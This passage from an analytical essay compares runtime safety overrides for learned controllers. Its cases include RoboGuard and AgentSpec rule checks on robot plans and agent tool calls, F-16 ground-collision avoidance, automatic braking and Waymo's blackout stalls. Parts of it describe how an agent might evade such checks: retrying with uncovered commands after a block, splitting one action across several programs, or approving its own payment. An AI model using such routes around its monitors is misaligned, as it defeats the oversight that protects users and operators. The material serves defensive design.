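### Filters beneath a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movements. The override sits between the model and the motors. In the design by Zhong and colleagues, such a model, a conventional planner and a library of skills together propose 8 or 16 candidate movements, each lasting up to two seconds. A network ranks them by predicted risk and progress, and a hand-written check removes any that this particular robot must not attempt:

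$$k^\star = \arg\min_k J_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(a^{(k)}, e) = 1.$$

$J_k$ is the network's score for candidate $a^{(k)}$, where lower is better, and $e$ is an exact description of the robot, including its size, joint limits and stopping distance. The network can only rank the candidates that $C$ allows. The robot carries out the first few steps of the candidate with the lowest score, then repeats the process. Each robot has its own check, because a stopping distance measured on one machine may be wrong for another.

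If the check removes every candidate, the robot can brake, reverse to the last state in which some movement was allowed, generate more candidates, or call for a human operator. Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries these fallbacks in order until one succeeds, and that braking is always available. Read literally, this means the robot would never try anything after braking. The later steps are presumably for getting a stopped robot moving again. Reversing needs its own check, since a person may have stepped behind the robot.

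Across 600 simulated episodes, the full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of a version with only the hand-written check and 3 points higher than that of a version with only the learned ranking, though the 3-point difference could be chance. If the ranking-only version ran without the check, as its name suggests, the check caused few or no task failures. The success rates do not measure how many collisions the check prevented.

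*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that proposes a Simplex switch for machines of this kind but does not test one. Its most concrete advice is that a perception network should send the monitor its uncertainty with every label, and report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was built for. The Cruise taxi might have stayed where it was if its collision software had been able to report "unknown".

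### RoboGuard and the robot's plan

A filter on motor commands can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but it can't identify a doorway as an emergency exit. RoboGuard therefore checks the robot's plan, which a language model writes as a series of commands such as `goto(region_1)`. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives RoboGuard three rules in ordinary English: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

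A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map. It writes the results in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. If the map showed a chemical spill in region 2, the translation might be

$$\Box\, \neg\, \text{goto}(\text{region}_2),$$

which means that at no step may the robot go to region 2. A conventional program joins all such statements with "and", converts them into a state machine and runs the plan through it command by command. If the plan breaks a rule, the program discards it and returns the safety requirements alone. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as far as possible, but the algorithm they print accepts either the whole plan or none of it.

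RoboGuard's hard-coded check provably rejects any plan that breaks the translated rules. The proof does not cover the translation, which a second learned model redoes each time the map changes. The failures occurred in this step. Some test scenarios, for example, required the second model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When it had to translate without first reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans that got through in one group of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

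### AgentSpec and the tool call

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, send a message or move money. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that a conventional program applies to such calls. One of their examples is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
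```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the check is a condition, in which the exclamation mark means "not". The last part sets the fallback. `user_inspection` asks a person, `stop` ends the task, `invoke_action` runs a prepared action, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model about the violation and has it plan again. A rule can run before an action, after a change in the surroundings, or when the agent declares its task finished.

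Wang and colleagues tested the language on a household robot, the Apollo driving system and an agent that writes and runs programs. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot. Without RoboGuard, their planner rejected nearly all harmful requests made directly, so the table gives results for prompts that another program had optimised to get round the planner's refusals.

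| System and agent | Test set | Unsafe behaviour | Safe tasks completed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, programs | 750 risky instructions | 333 of 422 programs flagged | Not tested | 2.83 ms |
| AgentSpec, household robot | 250 risky tasks, plus safe ones | From as much as 79% in one category to 0% in all ten | 58.6% before, 54.3% after | 1.11 ms |
| AgentSpec, driving | 8 law-breaking scenarios | Prevented in all 8 | Not tested | Not given |
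| RoboGuard, simulation | 70 prompts in three kinds of building or site | 92.3% before, 2.3% after | 100% before and after | One model query |
| RoboGuard, real robot | 35 prompts | 100% before, 0% after | 100% before and after | One model query |

Wang and colleagues write that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe program runs, but its rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79 per cent. The higher figure holds only without the two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. Leaving those out is reasonable, because inspection showed that their programs did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Of the other 31 unflagged programs, 22 are in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, where secrets leak through indirect signs such as timing. A human reviewer found 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, about one in six.

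The test set for programs contained only risky instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. The household test included safe tasks, and the robot lost about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have completed. RoboGuard blocked no safe tasks, but it was tested on only ten. A guard that blocks one safe task in ten on average would still block none in a set of ten about 35 per cent of the time.

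AgentSpec adds negligible delay to the 10 to 25 seconds that these agents spend on a task, unless a rule fires. The agent may then have to wait for a person or for another reply from the model. RoboGuard queries a model for every check, using about 4,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The resulting delay is acceptable before a robot sets off across an office, but probably too long when the robot must react immediately.

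Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. For the household robot, 96 per cent of the tasks these rules stopped were risky, but the rules stopped only 71 per cent of the risky tasks. One rule did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. For driving, the rules prevented five of the eight violations, and one rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A person could read the rules and find these faults before deployment, which is harder with faults in a network's weights.

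### When danger has no sensor and no shore

A hard-coded override works well for water in Minecraft because a program can detect the water, the agent can climb out, and dry land is safe. Agents that handle money, messages or household objects often lack these advantages.

No sensor can detect that a payment is going to the wrong person. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but the user may later have an employee with the same name. The rule checks the recipient against a list of relatives as a proxy for whether this is the Bob the user meant. It raises a false alarm when the user wants to pay the employee, and it can miss a payment to the wrong Bob when two relatives share the name.

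A monitor for payments must check each action before it runs, because a later check would come after the money has gone. This differs from a monitor for swimming, which can intervene once the agent is in the water. The payment check has to be based on the text of the tool call, often without a model that could simulate the consequences. AgentSpec also allows rules to fire after a change of state, but for a transfer or a sent message, such a rule would only record the harm.

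Refusing a single tool call usually leaves everything as it was, which makes stopping safer for software than for an aircraft. Stopping is riskier partway through a sequence of actions. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a robot fills a mug with water, picks it up and finds a laptop, and a rule ends the task just before it pours, leaving the robot beside the laptop with a full mug in its gripper. The test counts this as a success, but an override subtask like the water escape would then empty the mug into a sink. `invoke_action` could start such a retreat, but somebody would have to write one for each sequence that a rule might interrupt. An agent that has deleted an old database and not yet written the new one may have no retreat, and stopping it there would leave the data missing.

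### Replanning after a block

When a language model is told that its command failed, it will often try a different one. This is useful when a door is locked, but not when a safety rule deliberately blocked the command. AgentSpec's `llm_self_examine` encourages this behavior because it notifies the model of the violation and has it plan a corrective action while still pursuing the user's request. The notice can stop the model from repeatedly triggering the same rule, but it may also help the model find an action that the rule does not cover.

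Suppose that each new version of a forbidden action has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing the rules. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is then

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

The designer can limit the number of attempts, after which the agent stops or asks a person. The corrective action also has to pass every rule before the agent takes it, a requirement that AgentSpec's formal definition does not state. Ending the task at the first violation avoids retries and corrective actions, but leaves any remaining harmless work undone.

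RoboGuard is less vulnerable to replanning because its rules can forbid a place rather than a particular plan. If a rule forbids region 2, RoboGuard rejects any plan that sends the robot there, as long as the map is correct. In a test by Ravichandran and colleagues, a real robot was told to find and collide with a person. The map at first contained nobody, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot's mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard generated a new rule and blocked the approach.

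### Two narrow rules

Engineers can reply that a rule does not have to recognise every danger. If it covers one well-defined action, people can read it and test it, however unpredictable the model that proposes the action may be. For example, the household robot's rule against spills stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. An engineer could test the rule against every object in a house, and if the list omits an object that may get wet, the robot fails to complete a task but does not ruin something like a laptop. This rule prevented 96 of the 250 risky scenarios.

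The rule checks only the command `pour`, but AgentSpec's list of robot actions also includes `emptyLiquid`, `drop` and `throw`. If a planner received the block as a message and tried again, it could empty the mug over the laptop or drop it there. The robot has a fixed set of commands, so the engineer can easily attach the same check to each one that could release liquid. The check would still fail if the robot labelled the laptop as a houseplant. With that exception, the engineers' reply holds for the physical example, though they must write the rule carefully. Given a vague instruction about pouring, o1 produced a rule that banned all pouring, even onto houseplants.

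The transfer rule needs no perception, because the recipient is part of the tool call. A program can compare the recipient's account number with a list of account numbers, which also distinguishes between two people called Bob. The rule doesn't limit the amount, so it allows a transfer of $10,000 to the son as well as one of $100. An engineer can see this by reading the rule and add a condition that limits the amount.

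Other routes to the same payment are harder to block. If the agent can also run programs, it might reach the bank's website without ever calling `Transfer`, and no engineer can list every program that would do so. Another of Wang and colleagues' rules has this weakness. It triggers human inspection when a program both fetches a page from an unapproved website and outputs the contents. An agent could fetch the page in one program and print it in the next, so neither program would meet both conditions. The rule would catch this only if its check also examined earlier steps, which AgentSpec permits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the flow of data would make detection more accurate.

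The rule for payments is better placed in the bank's own payment service, because every request must pass through it. The service can require the user to confirm a new recipient, whether the request came from the transfer tool, a browser or a program. The confirmation request must reach the user through a channel the agent cannot operate, or the agent could approve its own payment.

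## When an override lowers total harm

A bank that asks customers to confirm every new payee prevents some thefts and delays many honest payments. Every override involves a similar trade, and the argument for adding one to an agent has five premises:

1. The designer foresaw the hazard.
2. The monitor fires in time.
3. The fallback behaviour works.
4. False activations do less harm than the override prevents.
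5. The override does not make hazards more frequent.

Engineers can test the monitor and the fallback before deployment. It is harder to check whether the designer foresaw the right hazards, how much harm false activations will cause, and whether people or policies will take more risks once the override is there.

### Harm with and without the override

Expected harm per hour is

$$H_{\text{without}} = hL, \qquad H_{\text{with}} = hL(1 - dq) + fc.$$

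| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Hazards per hour | 0.01 |
| $L$ | Harm per hazard if nothing prevents it | 100 |
| $d$ | Share of hazards the monitor detects in time | 0.9 |
| $q$ | Share of detected hazards in which the fallback prevents the harm | 0.95 |
| $f$ | False activations per hour | 2 |
| $c$ | Harm per false activation | 0.2 or 0.5 |

The values are invented and the unit of harm is arbitrary. If one in 100 cases of a car braking for no reason led to a rear-end collision causing 20 units of harm, $c$ would be 0.2. If heavier traffic raised the rate to one in 40, $c$ would be 0.5.

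Without the override, the agent does 1 unit of harm an hour. The override prevents $0.01 \times 100 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ units of this. False activations cost 0.4 units in light traffic, so the override is worth having, but they cost 1.0 in heavy traffic, where it does more harm than good. More generally, an override lowers total harm only if

$$\frac{f}{h} < \frac{dqL}{c}.$$

The example has 200 false activations for every hazard. The limit is about 427 in light traffic and 171 in heavy traffic.

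The detection rate also depends on where the hazards occur. Suppose that the monitor detects 30 per cent of hazards in the dark and 96.7 per cent in daylight. If a tenth of the hazards in the engineers' tests happened in the dark, they would have measured a rate of 0.9. If 70 per cent of the hazards in deployment happen in the dark, the rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.967 \approx 0.5.$$

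| Conditions | Harm prevented per hour | Harm from false activations | Total harm with the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, hazards as in the tests | 0.855 | 0.4 | 0.545 |
| Heavy traffic, hazards as in the tests | 0.855 | 1.0 | 1.145 |
| Light traffic, hazards mostly in the dark | 0.475 | 0.4 | 0.925 |

The formula assumes a failed fallback leaves the harm unchanged. In the Cruise accident, the fallback increased the harm by making the car drag a woman who was already under it. To cover such cases, $q$ has to be the average share of harm the fallback removes, which can be negative.

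A team can measure the harm an override causes much sooner than the harm it prevents. In 40 hours of testing, the example agent would have about 80 false activations and a two-in-three chance of meeting no real hazard. A team that judged the override by those 40 hours would probably make it less sensitive or switch it off. Uber's records had a similar imbalance, with many ordinary rear-end collisions and no pedestrian death until the one in Tempe.

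### The cost of a false activation

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, with a lift. A lift that wrongly detects someone in the doorway barely inconveniences its passengers, who can usually take the stairs, whereas closing the doors on a person could injure them. Lift engineers should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid failing to detect someone. An unnecessary pull-up in a fighter aircraft interrupts the mission, so Auto GCAS has to keep false alarms very rare.

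People may also respond to false activations by switching the override off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off. Suppose each false activation in the example has a 1 per cent chance of making the operator disable the override for good. At two false activations an hour, the override would stay on for 50 hours on average. An agent in service for 1,000 hours would be unprotected for about 950 of them.

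This risk helps explain the order of the requirements for Auto GCAS, which were first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and finally to prevent collisions. A simple sum of harms would give equal weight to a crash the system caused and a crash it prevented. But an override can prevent collisions only if pilots are willing to use it. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system, but write that it was critical to the system's acceptance.

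The designers also had to decide how long Auto GCAS should wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to define a nuisance-free activation as one that starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Waiting this long keeps false activations low, but it is only safe with a fast monitor and a thoroughly tested fallback.

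An override has drawbacks even if it never fires. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it adds components that can fail, requires more evidence for certification and gives attackers more ways to get in. They advise against an override if a simple main controller could do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Hazards missing from the list

An override protects only against the hazards its designer thought of. If those account for a share $s$ of the expected harm, the override prevents $s\,hLdq$. In light traffic, the example override breaks even when $s$ is 0.47, so a list that covers half of the harm prevents only slightly more harm than its false activations cause. With that list, a perfect monitor would prevent another 0.05 units of harm an hour, while extending the list to cover 60 per cent of the harm instead would prevent another 0.09. But a longer list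 is not always better, because each new rule can cause more false activations.

Even an override for a single hazard can need many requirements. Hobbs and colleagues write that designers can rarely define the full set of allowed states in practice, because safety also depends on other subsystems, the crew and equipment faults. Auto GCAS guards only against hitting the ground, but many of its requirements concern dangers that the recovery manoeuvre could create. For example, if the navigation system failed, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so it has separate hardware and software tests to detect such failures.

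Designers can also foresee a hazard but miss the combination of faults that leads to it. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The healthier of two computers was in charge of the fuel pumps, but a fault kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer blocked that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. Their rule for judging a computer's health did not account for one that could calculate the right commands but not send them.

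The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the household robot showed that lists written by a language model have gaps too. The test included only tasks that researchers had already thought of, so it cannot measure how many hazards both they and the model overlooked.

Other hazards arise between components, even when each has a working override. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one program that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, a trusted controller in the first program sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. A rover that left the station with 100 units of energy can safely travel until 50 remain only if the trip back takes no more energy than the trip out. Only the trusted steering controller guarantees this. If the first program switches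 to its trusted controller while the steering program keeps using its advanced one, the rover might need 60 units to get back and run out of power on the way.

Phan and colleagues solve this by making both programs switch together, and they prove that the rover then never runs out of power. Each program has a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Without contracts, engineers would have to analyse every combination of main and trusted controllers, which for ten components means 1,024 combinations. Somebody still has to realise that steering affects the battery and write that into a contract.

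### Taking more risk behind an override

People sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, which psychologists call risk compensation. If hazards become $k$ times as frequent after the designer adds an override, its benefit disappears when

$$k = \frac{hL - fc}{hL(1 - dq)}.$$

In light traffic this ratio is $0.6/0.145$, so hazards could become about four times as frequent before the gain vanished. If most hazards occur in the dark, the ratio is only $0.6/0.525$, and a 14 per cent increase in hazards would cancel the gain. With a weak monitor, a small increase in carelessness can therefore cancel the override's benefit.

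Most of the evidence concerns drivers. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports interviews with sixty drivers in Australia. Over-reliance and complacency were common, and drivers described changes in the risks they tolerated. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020) found a similar effect outside the protected car, where drivers who trusted an approaching vehicle's automatic brakes did less to protect themselves. An estimate of $h$ based only on the protected car would leave out this effect.

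These studies are good evidence that compensation happens, but they do not show that it cancels the benefit. Interviews cannot measure how much more often hazards occur, and a fourfold increase would be a very large change in behaviour. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2022) concludes from the literature that systems supporting the driver only in hazardous situations can improve safety. It rates automatic emergency braking as beneficial, and more so when combined with a collision warning, but finds the benefits less clear at higher levels of automation. One likely reason is that drivers who get help only in emergencies still have to drive the rest of the time, so they have less opportunity to stop paying attention.

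Designers may compensate more than drivers, because an override gives them a good reason to use riskier controllers. Hobbs and colleagues list the ability to test new algorithms on real machines among an override's advantages. The Robotarium, a laboratory where people run their own programs on small robots over the internet, could hardly allow this without an override. The staff could not realistically check every program, so a barrier filter prevents the robots from colliding.

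In such cases, the right comparison is with whatever the team would otherwise have deployed. Suppose a team without an override would have chosen a cautious agent with 0.002 hazards an hour, which does 0.2 units of harm an hour. With the override, it deploys the example agent instead, which does 0.545. The override prevents 0.855 units an hour that this agent would otherwise cause, but total harm still nearly triples. The bolder agent may still be worth deploying if it is much more useful, but the team could not justify the change as a safety improvement.

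The Tempe crash shows how two layers of protection can each encourage reliance on the other. Uber counted on the operator, and the operator left the driving to the car. A learned policy can also come to depend on an override during training. In the lake example, a dependent policy walked into water 1,000 times as often, while the override could offset only a fourfold increase.

### Engineered and trained safety

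Engineers who favour overrides argue that a simple layer they trust can limit the harm from a complex one they cannot verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with the task of sorting a list. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. The component then checks the order in a single pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person rearranges the items instead of the fast program.

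Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sorting achieves this perfectly because "in order" has an exact definition and is easy to check. In the formula, $d$ and $q$ are both 1, and a false activation only wastes time.

Software often cannot check whether a steering command is correct, so a Simplex switch checks only whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. It has a sophisticated new normal controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can stabilise. Hobbs and colleagues add that this kind of safety layer does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex.

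Sha states the guarantee only for a given fault model, which describes what can go wrong. One of his examples of an unverifiable component is a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. A dose limit would protect a patient who pressed it too often. But a limit chosen for most adults could be too high for someone unusually sensitive to the drug, and no proof about the limit would reveal this.

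The opposing view is that safety should be trained into the policy, because hand-written lists will always miss some hazards. A Minecraft policy trained on human recordings may learn to avoid cliffs and lava because the players did, even if no designer mentioned either. A careful policy also avoids the sudden handovers and false activations that come with an override. The spacecraft-docking experiments partly support this view, since a penalty for speeding taught some agents to dock reliably without an override.

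But those agents learned to obey a speed limit the designers had written down. A penalty needs a list of violations just as an override does, and recordings contain only the dangers people happened to meet. Hobbs and colleagues also object that safety rewards are difficult to weight and don't guarantee safe behavior once the agent is operating. This is a serious problem when a single failure can kill someone, because an average over training runs provides little information about the worst case.

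The published evidence for safe learning methods is also weaker than it looks. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies with the original code, they found that many comparisons were set up in ways that favoured the safe method. Some studies started only the safe agents from easier positions, while others tuned only the safe method or made the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes that no real machine would survive. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared after they corrected for such differences. Their criticism applies both to methods that train with an override and to those that rely on penalties, so it is not a reason to prefer either approach.

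Hobbs and colleagues write that an override should increase confidence in a system's safety, but that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary. This position is the most convincing because training can reduce hazards that nobody listed, and an override can limit the damage from a listed hazard when training fails.

The override and the learned policy still have to be adjusted to each other. Suppose that better training reduces hazards in the example from 0.01 to 0.001 an hour. Without an override, the agent does 0.1 units of harm an hour. The override prevents at most 0.086 of this, but its false activations in light traffic still cause 0.4 units, so keeping it unchanged would quadruple the harm. The override would be worth keeping only if false activations fell below about 0.43 an hour. They might fall somewhat without any change to the monitor, since a careful policy spends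 less time near danger.

Better training can also lower the monitor's detection rate. If the training removes 95 per cent of the hazards in daylight and none of those in the dark, the share that occur in the dark rises from 10 to about 70 per cent. The unchanged monitor would then detect only half of the remaining hazards.

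## What the record of deployed systems shows

Determining whether a real override lowers total harm requires counting hazards, rescues and false activations. Fighter aircraft and family cars have the longest records, but their overrides correct human pilots and drivers, not learned policies. Learned controllers with engineered fallbacks have a shorter record, and the most detailed recent data are on robotaxis.

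### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic voice warned him and that his instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

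The conditions were nearly ideal for an override, because the voice warning and radio calls could work only if the pilot was conscious, while the override needed only the aircraft's position, its motion and a map of the terrain. Its designers had put avoiding interference with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so it activated only after an alert pilot would have acted.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier AFRL announcement. Before the air force installed the system on about 640 aircraft, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. By AFRL's count, it has so far saved more people than forecast but fewer aircraft. The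 forecast may have excluded pilots who would have ejected in time, whereas the count includes everyone on board.

Counting a recovery as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, and harder when the pilot was distracted and might have looked up a second later. The count also omits flight hours, false activations and any crashes that happened with the system switched on, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

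AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground, though this is not an observed rate. Lockheed Martin's *F-16 Fighting Falcon* attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. If the 98 per cent applied to both, the override could prevent about a quarter of the losses and nearly three quarters of the deaths. A single hazard can therefore account for most of the harm, though few designers will find one that does.

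The evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works is stronger than the evidence for the number of lives saved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of flight tests produced about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, some over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. If every recovery succeeded, the true failure rate under those conditions was very probably below one in 500. Collecting as many trials from real emergencies would have taken centuries.

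In 2001, before the system entered service, Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their aircraft flew into the ground. The Air Force Reserve Command quotes Chris Keithley, a later commander of George's squadron, who believed that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

### Automatic emergency braking

Unlike F-16s, cars with the override can be compared with a large group of similar vehicles without it. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US government, published a study of 98 million vehicles. Automatic emergency braking reduced the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle by only 9 per cent.

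Lighting seems to explain part of that difference. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lights.

False braking is harder to measure, because drivers rarely report it when no collision follows. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, expanded an investigation of about three million Hondas after reports of braking with no obstacle ahead, including 47 crashes and 93 injuries. A rate per mile can't be calculated from these reports, and some of the drivers may have missed a real hazard. But a study that counts only how often the equipped car hits the one in front would leave out crashes in which it braked for nothing and the car behind hit it.

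### From human operators to learned policies

Part of this evidence also applies to learned policies. The position of the ground doesn't depend on who or what is flying, and a roll and pull-up works as well after a neural network's mistake as after a human pilot's.

The monitor's success rate is less likely to carry over to learned policies, because the same problem can affect both a policy and its monitor. High acceleration drains blood from a pilot's brain without affecting the terrain map, but a dark camera image can mislead both a learned policy and its monitor.

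People also need the override much less often than learned policies do. Across a fleet of hundreds of F-16s, it has been credited with only one or two saves a year, whereas some of the simulated docking agents triggered theirs more than 100 times in a single run. A monitor that misses one danger in 20 is a reasonable last defence against rare lapses, but not against a policy that repeatedly relies on it.

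Returning control after an override is also easier with a person than with a learned policy. A pilot who wakes up at 3,000 feet will not resume the dive, but a learned policy may head back into danger.

Human drivers as a group change slowly, so a crash study of last year's drivers is a fair guide to next year's. A software update, however, changes every copy of a learned policy at once. The override may then face a new mix of hazards, and statistics collected before the update describe the previous controller.

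### Balloons, cooling plants and a test aircraft

Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons steered by rising or sinking into winds blowing in the right direction. Marc Bellemare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for steering them, and described its flights in *Nature* in 2020. Over 39 days above the Pacific, balloons using the learned policy stayed within 50 kilometres of their target 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Loon's hand-designed controller.

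The researchers later released a simulator with three hand-written safety layers, which replace commands that would take the balloon too low, overstrain its envelope or run down its battery. The Pacific test compared two ways of steering, so it provides good evidence that a learned policy can beat an engineered one in service. It did not compare balloons with and without safety layers.

DeepMind and Google described a similar division of labour in 2018, for the cooling plants of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and recommended the best ones within the operators' limits. A local control system checked the recommendations again before applying them. If the learned system broke its constraints or lost its connection, the plant returned to its ordinary rules, and operators could also make the switch by hand. Energy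 savings, relative to the plant's earlier operation, grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. This figure does not measure how much the checks contributed to safety.

A cooling plant is well suited to a fallback. The old rules had run it for years, so the recoverable set was large and the backup could do the whole job. Sprague and Ögren's theorem about behaviour trees requires such a controller.

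In 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA let learned policies fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software with a switch, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This count of zero is one of the few published figures for how often a fallback was used. It is encouraging about the policies, but it provides no evidence about what happens after a safety pilot disengages the software.

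### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis trigger their fallbacks often and publicly enough to leave a record. Waymo has thousands of them in service, running a combination of learned and engineered software. When a car is uncertain how to proceed, it can stop and request advice from a remote employee. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee advises on the safest action but does not drive the car, which typically then proceeds. In override terms, the car's uncertainty is the alarm, stopping is the fallback behaviour, and the advice permits the hand-back.

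Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a confirmation request first. With so many lights out, the cars sent far more requests than usual. Staff fell behind, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes.

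In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. One car could stop more than once, so the count does not support several later reports of more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

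Accounts published so far report no injuries from the stops, but the stops did obstruct emergency responders. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That is compatible with the SFCTA's account, since even a few obstructions can have serious effects when one involves an ambulance.

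Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That ratio can work as long as cars ask for help independently. Suppose each answer takes a minute and each car asks once an hour. The staff then receive 50 requests a minute and can handle 70. Now let a power cut make 500 of the cars ask after every five minutes of driving. Requests jump to about 140 a minute, and the queue grows until a car waits nearly ten minutes for an answer. At that point about two thirds of the 500 cars are standing in the street at any moment. (Only the staff and fleet sizes are real, and the example assumes that everyone is on duty and all cities share one queue.)

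Each stop was cautious on its own, but hundreds of cars stopping at once caused harm that testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suggests this may be difficult with software that treats each car separately. He also notes that if the power cut had taken down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any advice.

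Smith questions whether a pause in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that a robotaxi's fallback is supposed to reach. In his view, a car that stops where a human driver would not and waits for help arguably belongs in the industry's level 3, for systems that rely on a person to take over, rather than level 4, for systems that do not. Waymo could reasonably reply that a stationary car is less dangerous than one driving through a dark intersection without a reliable way to tell when to go. That is true of one car on an ordinary evening, but much less clear when fire engines need to use the road behind it.

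Waymo responded by making the fallback less common. The television journalist Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's product director said at the hearing that the company could now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so cars need not send a query about each dark traffic light. This addresses the cause of the queue more directly than extra staff would.

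It also removes a check, and the evidence that the cars can operate safely without that check is incomplete. According to KQED, Waymo said its cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections that day without incident. If the crossings were independent, that record would put the true incident rate below about one in 2,300 with 95 per cent confidence. But some of those crossings presumably followed a remote confirmation, so the record reflects the policy together with its override, while the new arrangement relies on the policy alone.

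### Robotaxis in flooded roads

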